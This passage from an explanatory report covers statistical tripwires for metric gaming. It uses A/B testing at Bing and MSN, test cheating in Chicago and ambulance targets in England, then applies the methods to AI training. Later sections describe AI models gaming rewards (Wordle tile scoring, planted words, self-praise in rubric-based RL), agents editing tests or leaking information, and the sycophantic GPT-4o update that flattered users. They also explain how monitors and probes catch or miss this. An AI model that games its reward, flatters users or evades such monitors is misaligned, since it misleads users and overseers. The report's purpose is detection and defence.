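Users who didn't find what they wanted searched again. Ads also looked more relevant beside bad results, so users clicked them more. Nobody had tried to game the metrics, but a team that judged experiments by either number would have kept the bug. Bing could also have raised both numbers by deliberately making its results worse.

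To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so only the other two factors can differ much. The made-up figures below show why the split helps.

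| Situation | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Better results, so users come back more often | 11 | 2.0 | 22 |
| Worse results, so users repeat their searches | 10 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Worse results, after some users start going elsewhere | 9 | 2.4 | 21.6 |

Sessions per user, unlike queries per user, can be used to tell the second row from the third. In the third row, the only early sign of the problem is that sessions per user doesn't rise. It falls later, once people take some of their searches to a competitor. Kohavi and colleagues don't report sessions per user during the bug. Their case for the metric is that satisfied users return more often.

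Bing's experimenters made sessions per user a key part of the search engine's main metric, and advised that experiments aimed at revenue should not reduce sessions per user. Queries per session is harder to use because it can fall either when users find their answer sooner or when they give up.

Sessions per user has weaknesses too. Someone who takes a 40-minute break while planning a holiday starts a second session without being any more satisfied. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began.

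The measure is also imprecise, and running an experiment for longer doesn't help. The uncertainty in the percentage change is roughly proportional to:

(standard deviation / mean) / √(number of users)

For most metrics, uncertainty shrinks as an experiment continues and more users enter it. For sessions per user, the standard deviation grows faster than the mean because the gap between frequent and occasional visitors keeps widening. This cancels the benefit of the extra users. In Bing's data, the uncertainty changed by less than 10% over 31 days. A team that needs a more precise estimate must put more users into the experiment each day. Otherwise, it may see no significant fall in sessions and wrongly conclude that users are content.

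The damage from a bad version can also last longer than the test. In another Bing experiment, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and the affected groups had not fully recovered three months later. Bing reused the same groups of users for later experiments, so an old bug could distort the results of a new feature. The company fixed this by assigning users to new groups for each experiment.

### Checking the experiment itself

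An A/B test is valid only if the groups are still comparable when the company counts them. If a slow page drives away impatient users before the site records their visit, the remaining users may look more satisfied than average even though nothing has improved. Analysts can detect such losses simply by comparing the number of users in each group with the planned split. They call a difference larger than chance would explain a sample ratio mismatch. *Sample Ratio Mismatch and Other Trust-Related Guardrail Metrics* (2020), a chapter of a textbook on A/B testing, recommends this check for every experiment.

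The calculation uses a chi-square statistic:

χ² = sum over groups of (observed users − expected users)² / expected users

*Frequently Asked Questions*, the help page of a retired browser extension that ran the check, gives the results of a real test with a planned 50–50 split. A conversion is a visit in which the user does what the site's owners want, such as buying something.

| | Control | Treatment |
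|---|---|---|
| Users recorded | 9,463 | 7,681 |
| Conversions | 235 | 193 |
| Conversion rate | 2.48% | 2.51% |

The treatment seems slightly better. But the total is 17,144 users, so each group should have had about 8,572. Both groups are off by 891, which gives:

χ² = 891²/8,572 + 891²/8,572 ≈ 185

The next step is to convert the χ² of 185 into a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the assignment and counting had worked properly. With two groups, a χ² of about 12 corresponds to a p-value of 0.0005, so the p-value for 185 is far smaller. About 1,800 users were missing from the treatment group. Investigators found that the new version took about five seconds longer to load, which had interfered with the tracking.

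Nobody knows whether the missing users converted. If none did, the treatment's true rate would be about 2.04%, nearly 18% below the control's. If all did, the rate would be about 21%. The first assumption is much more plausible, but the data aren't enough to determine the true rate, so the apparent improvement of 1% is meaningless.

This check depends on the number of users as well as the percentages. If the planned split is even, an observed split of 52% to 48% is unremarkable with 1,000 users (χ² = 1.6) but a clear sign of a fault with 100,000 (χ² = 160). The check is deterministic, needs only the two counts and the planned split, and doesn't use the metric that the team hopes to raise.

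Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* explains that the company's testing system runs the check before it shows results, and raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.0005. In one analysis, about 6% of Microsoft's experiments failed the check. Chance alone would make one in 2,000 sound experiments fail, so nearly all of these alarms had a real cause.

A team at MSN, Microsoft's news site, increased the number of cards in a rotating image display from 12 to 16, and recorded engagement fell. The experiment also failed the sample-ratio check. Some users had clicked through the new display so often that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data. After Microsoft corrected this, the results showed that the new version had increased engagement. Missing users are often the ones a change affected most, so losing a small number can reverse a result.

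A mismatch can also arise without any fault in the data if the company doesn't assign users one by one. If a firm that sells office software assigns whole customer companies to each version, one customer with 5,000 employees can unbalance the groups by chance. *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (2025) warns that such nested accounts greatly complicate the check. Equal numbers also don't prove that the groups are comparable, because two groups can lose the same number of users for different reasons.

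The same kind of mismatch can occur inside a single metric. In another MSN experiment, a one-line code change made home page links open in a new browser tab, and the page's average load time rose by 8.32%. The increase looked like a serious guardrail violation, but the total time spent loading the page hardly changed because the treatment group loaded it 7.8% fewer times (0.922 × 1.0832 ≈ 0.999). Dmitriev and colleagues explain that users in the control group had to return to the home page after reading an article, and these repeat loads were very fast because the browser had saved the page. The new version made them unnecessary, leaving only the slower first loads in the average.

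They therefore recommend logging the numerator and denominator of every ratio separately. In a third MSN experiment, moving a block of links higher up the page lowered its click rate by 40%, because clicks rose by 74% while the number of times users were shown the block rose by 200%.

Faulty measurement can also make a change look good. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bing ran extra code whenever a user clicked on a search result. The code slowed the site slightly, yet users appeared to click more. Websites recorded clicks by sending a small message to a server, and browsers such as Chrome, Firefox and Safari often cancelled this message when the user left the page. The delay gave more messages time to arrive. Internet Explorer did not cancel them, so a real increase in clicks should have appeared there too. Splitting the result by browser reveals the error, much as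 splitting the mentions of goblins by personality helped OpenAI find their cause.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and the decision to launch in more detail.

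The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them, so the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, including most of those on behaviour, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because the users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

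The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had just begun to reward thumbs-up ratings, so it could produce high ratings in the test even if the responses weren't good for users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before and had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of the required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

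OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and to introduce an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback. In its first post, OpenAI had said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

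Neither post gives a figure for how sycophantic the model was or describes the new tests in detail. A cheap one is possible, however. The thumbs buttons record approval at the moment of reading, and the easiest way to get approval is to agree. A model that does this should give in more often when a user is wrong. A team could take a fixed set of multiple-choice questions and ask each one twice, first neutrally and then with the user claiming that a wrong answer is right:

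yielding rate = questions answered correctly only when asked neutrally / questions answered correctly when asked neutrally

A program can score this without an LLM judge, and the team can compare each new version with the last. The rate could rise harmlessly if some questions are ambiguous, because a model may reasonably defer to the user on those. The rate also wouldn't capture much of what went wrong in April. There is no answer key for detecting replies that encourage someone's anger, so a team would still need testers to read conversations and would have to take their doubts seriously.

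### Answer sheets in Chicago

When schools began to face rewards and penalties for test scores, some teachers had a reason to change their students' answers. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for signs of this in the Chicago public schools, using every student's answer to every question on a standardized test for grades 3 to 8 from 1993 to 2000. They combined two kinds of evidence, each of which helps rule out innocent explanations for the other. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms each year.

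The first is a jump in scores that doesn't last. Altered answers raise this year's score without teaching the students anything, so the class should do unusually badly the following year. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class by its average gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, within the same subject, grade and year. They then calculated:

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

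Squaring gives extra weight to extreme changes. The next table uses invented ranks.

| Class | Rank this year | Rank next year | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary class | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Class with a very good teacher | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Class whose teacher changed the answers | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.81 |

Good teaching is the main innocent explanation for a large gain. The formula's second term accounts for this, because students should keep more of a gain that came from good teaching. Some decline is still normal, since an exceptional year usually includes some luck. A weak teacher the next year is unlikely to explain a large fall, because students from one class typically moved on to several different classes.

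The second kind of evidence is the pattern of answers within a class. Jacob and Levitt used four measures:

- The least likely block of identical answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same run of questions on many answer sheets.
- The overall similarity of the students' answers, with extra weight on unexpected ones.
- How much this similarity varies from question to question. A teacher who emphasized certain topics can make a class's answers similar. If the teacher changed only selected questions, the similarity should be extreme on those and normal elsewhere.
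- The difficulty of the questions that students got right, compared with other students who had the same total score. Missing easy questions while solving hard ones is suspicious.

The first measure uses a statistical model to predict how likely each student was to choose each answer, based on the student's background and on past and future scores. It is suspicious if all 15 students in a weak class answer the last five questions correctly, but not if ten bright students all get the first five right, since those questions are usually easy. If each student in the weak class had a 30% chance of getting each question right, the probability of all 15 getting the last five right would be 0.3⁷⁵, or about 1 in 10³⁹.

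That figure is unrealistic because it treats the answers as independent, even though classmates share lessons. Jacob and Levitt made the same simplification, but they used the results only to rank classes against each other, so the error matters only if it is larger in some classes than in others. They ranked each class on all four measures and added the squares of the ranks, as they had done for the scores.

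In classes that were unlikely to have cheated, an unusual score history did not make unusual answers much more common. The number of classes with both could therefore be used to estimate how many had cheated. Suppose 100 of 1,000 classes have suspicious scores and 100 have suspicious answers. If the two were unrelated, about 10 classes would have both. If 50 do, cheating probably explains most of the extra 40.

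To test the method, Jacob and Levitt altered real answers to imitate cheating. The method missed many moderate cases, which is one reason to treat 4–5% as a minimum. When they assigned students to imaginary classes at random, the method found little cheating, so the calculation itself was not producing the pattern. Classes that seemed to cheat in one subject were also more likely to seem to cheat in another.

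The best evidence came when Jacob and Levitt, with the cooperation of the Chicago schools, retested some classes under conditions in which teachers could not interfere. Scores dropped sharply in the suspected classes, while classes not under suspicion kept their gains. If students had just made less effort on the second test, scores should have dropped in both groups.

Cheating also responded to incentives, as expected. Test results became much more important in Chicago after a change of leadership in 1996, especially for low-achieving students. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes but did not rise in the others.

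This method is reproducible, but it requires more work than most tripwires, and SCORE, unlike the answer patterns, is available only after the next year's test. The number of erased answers is a still simpler statistic, but Jacob and Levitt could not use it because they did not have the paper forms. They cite a 1996 case at a Connecticut school where the testing company found up to five times as many erasures as at other schools in the district, 89% of them changing a wrong answer to a right one. Students checking their work could also have produced this pattern, so the school held a new test, and scores were significantly lower.

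### Times just inside a target

From 2001, the English health service gave each of its organizations a public star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) lists four situations that look the same when an organization reports that it has met its targets. All may be well, performance may have suffered in areas that nobody measured, staff may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or somebody may have manipulated the data.

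Individual records can help to separate these cases. English ambulance services, for example, had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within 8 minutes. A count of calls inside and outside the limit shows only whether a service met the target. A histogram of response times can also show whether an unusual number fall just inside it:

pile-up ratio = responses in the last minute before the limit / responses in the first minute after it

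The table gives four hypothetical services, each with 1,000 calls.

| Service | Under 6 min | 6–7 | 7–8 | 8–9 | 9–10 | Over 10 | Within 8 min | Pile-up ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target | 430 | 130 | 120 | 110 | 90 | 120 | 68% | 1.1 |
| Crews become faster | 520 | 125 | 105 | 90 | 70 | 90 | 75% | 1.2 |
| Staff rewrite times just over 8 minutes | 430 | 130 | 190 | 40 | 90 | 120 | 75% | 4.8 |
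| Crews aim for 8 minutes | 350 | 170 | 230 | 60 | 80 | 110 | 75% | 3.8 |

The last three services all just meet the target, but only one has become faster across its whole range of response times. The pile-up ratio distinguishes it from the other two, and the rest of the histogram helps distinguish those two from each other. Rewriting times moves calls across the limit but leaves the fastest responses unchanged. In the last row, some responses that used to take less than 6 minutes have become slower. Bevan and Hood call this a threshold effect: a target pushes slow performers to improve but also gives fast ones a reason to let their performance slip.

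A pile-up can have innocent causes, and rounding is the first to check. If crews write down whole minutes, a response of 8 minutes and 20 seconds becomes 8 minutes and may count as a success. Similar peaks at 10 and 15 minutes, where there is no target, would support this explanation. Staff may also have hurried to reach patients whose wait was nearing the limit, in which case the times are accurate. An independent record, such as the vehicle's satellite tracking, can show whether the recorded times are accurate, but not whether rushing to one patient made another wait longer.

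The team can use records from before the target was set as a baseline. Bevan and Hood point to another option, comparing England with the other UK countries, where governments did not publish star ratings or tie performance to direct sanctions.

Pile-ups have occurred in hospital data. Under an English standard introduced in 2012, at least 92% of patients should have been waiting less than 18 weeks for treatment after a referral. Between 2015 and 2020, the number of hospital trusts spiked right at the 92% threshold. This suggests that some hospitals chose which patients to treat with the target in mind, when medical need should have decided. The improvements under such targets may still have been real. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by the London School of Economics, credits such targets with a sharp and steady fall in English waiting times.

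Other ways to meet a target leave no pile-up. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes how services sent several vehicles to the same emergency call to be sure that one arrived within 8 minutes. The recorded time was genuine, but one in four vehicles turned back before reaching the patient. Less urgent patients, for whom there was no target, sometimes waited hours. The useful statistic here is the number of vehicles sent per call, with major accidents counted separately because they may need several. Waiting times for less urgent patients would show part of the harm.

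Bevan and Hood mention a similar problem at doctors' surgeries. The government wanted family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, and in many areas patients found that they could no longer book an appointment further ahead than that. Every recorded wait was short, even for patients who had wanted an appointment the following week and had to call again. The share of appointments booked more than two days ahead would have dropped to almost zero, which improved service alone would not explain, because some people always prefer a later date.

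## Setting alarm levels and responding to an alarm

A tripwire produces a number for every batch, day or experiment, and a team has to set a threshold for how far that number may move before somebody investigates. A low threshold causes more false alarms, while a high one leaves more gaming undetected and lengthens the detection delay, the time between the start of the gaming and the alarm.

### Setting a threshold from honest cases

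Teams usually have many examples of honest behaviour and few or none of gaming, so they can set the threshold from the honest examples alone. Suppose a team has word counts for 10,000 rollouts it trusts. If it sets the threshold at the value that only 100 of them exceed, the false-alarm rate is 1%. With only 100 trusted rollouts, one or two unusual cases would determine the threshold.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which tests ways of detecting failures by AI agents, sets thresholds like this at false-alarm rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. A user can choose among these thresholds without any examples of failure, but needs examples to measure how many failures each one catches.

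Some statistics limit how low a team can set the false-alarm rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if some share of honest cases gets the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything must flag at least that share of them. For example, if 3% of honest agents change a test file, a yes-or-no check for changed test files has a false-alarm rate of 3%. A team that wants a lower rate needs a finer statistic, such as the number of assertions removed.

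A false-alarm rate measured on one set of honest cases may also be wrong for another. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on agents that might be recruited into leaking information. In one test, the threshold was meant to flag about 5% of the episodes where the agent refused, but it flagged 29%. A team should therefore test a new threshold on honest cases that weren't used to set it.

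### Adding up small shifts

A threshold on single values can miss a small shift that lasts. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, detects such shifts by keeping a running total of how far the statistic has been above its baseline:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / σ

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

Here xᵢ is the latest value, and μ and σ are the baseline's mean and standard deviation. The total C starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when C exceeds a limit h. The constant k makes the total shrink while the statistic stays near its baseline. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect quickly, measured in standard deviations. Because the total can't go below zero, a long quiet period doesn't delay a later alarm. A second total can track decreases in the same way.

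*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, uses a simulated example with a baseline mean of 50, a standard deviation of 5, k = 0.5 and h = 5. After the seventh value, the true mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations.

| Value number | x | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
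| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

At the eighth value, for instance, C becomes 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59. The alarm sounds at the twelfth value, the fifth after the shift. A conventional limit of three standard deviations would have missed the shift, because no value in the run reached 65, and the highest, 60.7, came before the shift.

The chapter also compares how many values each rule needs, on average, before it raises an alarm:

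| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Three-standard-deviation limit | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much sooner than a simple limit and gives fewer false alarms. The simple limit detects large shifts slightly sooner, so engineers often use both. Raising the CUSUM threshold h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection.

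These averages assume that the values are independent and that the baseline is known and constant. During training, consecutive values tend to be similar, and learning without gaming also shifts many statistics, so false alarms may be more frequent. A team can estimate the actual false alarm rate by applying the rule to logs of earlier runs that it believes were free of gaming.

A different version of CUSUM works for yes-or-no outcomes. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes its use in monitoring surgeons' results. The analyst chooses an acceptable event rate θ₀ and a worrying one θ₁. Each event adds log(θ₁/θ₀) to the total, and each case without an event adds log((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)), which is negative.

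Suppose a tripwire normally flags 1% of rollouts and the team wants to know if that rate doubles to 2%. Each flagged rollout adds 0.693 to the total, and each unflagged one subtracts about 0.010. At the normal rate, the changes over 100 rollouts add up to about −0.31, so the total stays near zero. At the doubled rate, they add up to about +0.39, so the total climbs towards the limit.

### Why most flags can be false

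When gaming is rare, even a good tripwire flags mostly honest rollouts. Suppose 0.1% of 100,000 rollouts involve gaming, and a tripwire flags 90% of those and 1% of the honest ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or 8%, are real. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, gives the general formula:

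share of flags that are real = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of rollouts that involve gaming, s is the share of gaming rollouts that the tripwire flags, and f is the false-alarm rate.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. He concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. The same is true in the example above. Catching every gaming rollout instead of 90% of them would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.09% would raise it to 50%.

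Test results often hide how many flags would be wrong when failures are rare, because test sets contain so many failures. In one evaluation in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, 144 of 165 records contained a failure, and at least 97% of the flags were correct. The paper calculates that for a detector that catches 63% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 10%, about 25% of flags would be correct if 5% of cases were failures. If 1% were failures, about 6% would be correct.

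The paper therefore advises teams to choose a threshold based on how many alerts they can handle. At five minutes each, the 1,089 flagged rollouts in the example would take about 90 hours to read. A reader would still find about eight gaming rollouts in every 100 flagged ones, compared with one in every 1,000 chosen at random.

The flag rate for the whole batch provides further evidence. Without gaming, the tripwire would flag 1.00% of the rollouts. With gaming, it flags 1.09%. The standard error of the flag rate is:

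√(0.01 × 0.99 / 100,000) ≈ 0.031 percentage points

The increase is therefore about 2.8 standard errors, which chance alone would produce in roughly one batch in 400. A statistic too weak to judge a single rollout can still reveal a change in the batch. With 1,000 rollouts, the same increase would be only 0.3 standard errors.

The calculation assumes that the team knows the baseline rate exactly. If the team estimated the 1.00% from another 100,000 rollouts, the difference between the two rates would be only 2.0 standard errors. Rollouts on the same prompt also tend to trigger the same flags, which makes the uncertainty larger. A legitimate change that raises the rate by the same amount would produce the same test result as gaming.

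### Many tripwires at once

False alarms accumulate as a team adds tripwires. If it runs 50 independent ones, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

On average, the team would investigate a false alarm every two days. Lowering each tripwire's daily false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the chance of any false alarm on a given day to about 5%, but the tripwires would miss more gaming. If a statistic follows a normal distribution and gaming raises its daily value by three standard deviations, the stricter threshold would reduce the chance of detecting the gaming on a given day from 75% to 46%. The team could keep the looser threshold for tripwires that detect the most damaging gaming strategies.

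Tripwires are rarely independent. For example, word count and compression ratio both rise when a model pads its answers with repetition. Related tripwires cause false alarms on fewer days than independent ones would, but several may go off together, so a team should not treat three such alarms as three separate pieces of evidence.

Repeated checks with one tripwire can be related too. In the leaking experiment, a 5% false-alarm rate per action would have flagged 69% of episodes if the flags had been independent. It actually flagged 59%, because flags clustered in the same episodes. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* concludes from this that the rate per action determines the workload when a flag sends one action to a reviewer, but the rate per episode is the one to control when a flag halts the whole episode. Similarly, a team that stops training whenever a tripwire goes off should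 calculate the chance of a false stop per training run, across all its tripwires.

### Benign controls

A statistic may change because a model is gaming its metric or merely because training has changed the model. A team can check whether an alarm is specific to gaming by comparing the suspect model with a benign control, a model that has changed as much but isn't gaming its metric.

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) describes an experiment with such a control. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct played Wordle, which gives the player six attempts to guess a hidden word. After each guess, green tiles mark letters in the right place and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere in the word. The intended goal was to solve games quickly. The flawed metric gave points for tiles, with more for yellow than for green, so a player could score well by putting the word's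 letters in the wrong places.

One experiment used logs of 2,000 games played by a model trained to be honest, with 15% of its guesses chosen at random from the 156 allowed words. The experiment tested whether the probabilities that this model and another model gave to the logged guesses could show that the other model was gaming the metric. One gaming model solved more games than the model it started from (64.5% against 53.0%), but it took longer, so its score for the intended goal fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

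Effective sample size is the share of logged games that still provide useful information after the analyst reweights them to imitate the new model. It mainly measured how far each model had moved from the one in the logs. The initial results had suggested it as a simple test for gaming, because it was close to zero for every gaming model and 0.64 for an honest model trained with slightly different settings. But it was only 0.03 for another honest model, which had become much better at the game.

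To compare models that had moved equally far from the logs, the author adjusted the randomness of an honest model's guesses until the variance of its reweighting factors was close to the gaming model's. This benign control played better than the original honest model. The author then tested six statistics, including effective sample size. To pass, a statistic had to separate the control from the gaming model and track the gap between the metric and the intended goal more closely than it tracked distance from the logs.

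None of the six passed. Three separated the two models perfectly but did not track the gap closely enough to meet the second condition. This negative result has a weakness, because the gap estimates came from the same reweighted games and were unreliable for the gaming model.

Another statistic looked more promising. The exploration floor is the small probability, about 0.001, that the logged model gave to words it chose only through random exploration. The author measured how often each new model chose such words:

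| Model | Effective sample size | Share of guesses at the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, slightly different training | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Trained on a flawed metric but not gaming | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Honest, much better player | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Worse on both the metric and the goal | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Higher metric, goal unchanged | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Three gaming models | 0.00 | 0.15–0.16 |

The share was at most 0.05 for the benign models and at least 0.15 for the gaming ones. The author calls this a candidate pattern and not a detector. It comes from one random seed, one small model and one flawed metric, and the gaming models learned from scripted examples instead of discovering the strategy in training. A gaming model that used familiar words, or an honest one with unusual preferences, could break the pattern, but the author built neither. The model that was worse on both measures also had a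 high share, so the statistic may indicate unfamiliar behaviour in general.

A suitable benign control for a tripwire in an ordinary training run might be an earlier version of the model, trained for the same number of steps on a reward the team trusts. If the tripwire fires for both versions, the alarm shows only that training has changed the model, and the team still needs to find out how.

### Positive controls

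If a tripwire doesn't fire, there may be no gaming, or the tripwire may not work. To test the tripwire, a team can plant a gaming strategy and see whether it fires. This test, called a positive control, also gives an estimate of the tripwire's detection rate and separation.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a very simple version. The company, which provides tools for training AI models, secretly rewarded Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct for using a particular word. The reward was:

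reward = (1 − w) × score on the visible task + w × (1 if the word appears, otherwise 0)

A word search could then show exactly which responses contained the planted strategy. In one set of runs, the visible task was to write a story about an ancient forest.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
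| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. A rare strategy took longer to spread, but it still spread.

Counting the responses that contained "Tuesday" could have detected this much earlier. Each step used a batch of 128 responses. At the word's starting rate, three or more of them would contain it by chance about once in 800 steps. An alarm set at three would probably have sounded when only about 2% of responses contained the word.

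A team may not know which word to count. Prime Intellect found that rewarding "Tuesday" also changed how often other words appeared. For example, the share of stories with "iron" rose by 20 percentage points. The model seemed to be writing a different kind of story to fit "Tuesday" in. Rewarding "copper" had almost no effect on other words, since copper fits easily into a forest story. Changes in other words can therefore reveal some planted strategies but not others.

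The company also reports that the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the point where half the responses contained the word. This is expected, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. The peak therefore comes too late to serve as an early warning.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted more realistic strategies. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses two LLM judges. One scores each response normally, and the other adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature. The four features were specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions.

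The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover. In the Wordle experiments, seven attempts to produce gaming through reinforcement learning failed. A later model met the test for gaming because its score on the intended goal had fallen by 0.051, but in two repetitions the score hardly changed. A team should therefore confirm that the model has learned a planted strategy before concluding that a tripwire missed it.

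The CHERRL judges score separately, so the team could estimate when gaming began. They tracked the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature, and looked for the first step at which each exceeded its threshold. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common step as the onset. They then compared it with the onsets estimated by automated detectors that could see the training logs but not the separate scores.

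| Tasks and planted feature | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Date from log-reading agent | Date from fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, specific words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, layout | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| Health, specific words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | Missed |
| Health, blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | Missed |
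| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | Missed |

The layout strategy's share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, so its measured onset depends heavily on the thresholds. When a change is this gradual, a team should report detection delay as a range.

The fixed monitor is a language model that examines each training step separately. It missed three of the six cases, and a version that was also given the scores also missed three. The log-reading agent, also based on a language model, detected all six. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what has changed, and counts that feature through the log to find when it started. This can reveal a steady increase in self-praise even when each response may look normal by itself.

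All six runs contained gaming, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a run without any. A full test needs such runs as well as ones with planted strategies.

### Responding to an alarm

The first response to a serious alarm is to save the model and pause training. In a product or public service, the equivalent is to postpone a launch or a bonus payment. The pause matters because gaming can spread quickly while people investigate. In five of the six CHERRL runs with gaming, the planted behaviour increased by at least 40% in the 100 steps after its onset.

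Holding a run for every flag would be too disruptive. One option in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* is to halt an agent only when two different detectors flag the same action. A team could similarly send individual flags to reviewers and hold the run only if the batch's flag rate crosses its threshold or a second statistic for the same strategy also moves.

The next step is to read samples of both flagged and unflagged rollouts. The flagged ones show whether the alarm is real. If 8% of flagged rollouts contain gaming, a reviewer who reads 10 of them has a 43% chance of seeing none, and one who reads 30 has about an 8% chance. A few flagged rollouts without gaming are therefore weak evidence that the alarm was false.

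Reading unflagged rollouts shows whether the suspicious behaviour is equally common in them. If it is, the statistic is not measuring what the team thought. Unflagged rollouts may also reveal gaming that the tripwire missed, although a small sample would almost certainly not include any of the 10 missed cases among 98,911 in the earlier example. The reviewers should not know which rollouts were flagged, since this could influence their judgement. It also helps to include rollouts from before the alarm, as the log-reading agent did.

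The team should then split the statistic by segment, such as task type, prompt, user setting or date. OpenAI traced its goblins to one personality this way. A split can also reveal that the mix of tasks has changed. Suppose a tripwire flags 0.5% of honest rollouts on easy tasks and 2% on hard ones. If the share of hard tasks rises from 33% to 40%, the overall flag rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, even though the model behaves as before. Gaming caused about the same increase in the earlier example. Splitting also creates more chances for false alarms, so the team should confirm a suspicious segment on new data.

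Once the team understands the cause, it can repair the metric or the environment. If a model is editing tests, for instance, the team can score the model's work against a protected copy of the tests. The team should usually resume training from a model saved before the gaming began, since later versions may have learned to game the metric. The team can also subtract reward from flagged rollouts, but this makes the tripwire part of the optimized metric.

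Sometimes the team can also change which tasks the model sees and when. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes. They built a simulator that learns from a few small runs how gaming spreads between prompts, and used it to identify risky prompts and compare task orders. Presenting easy tasks before hard ones made gaming worse. The best orders they found did not remove the loopholes, but real training ran 96.6% longer before half the rollouts involved gaming.

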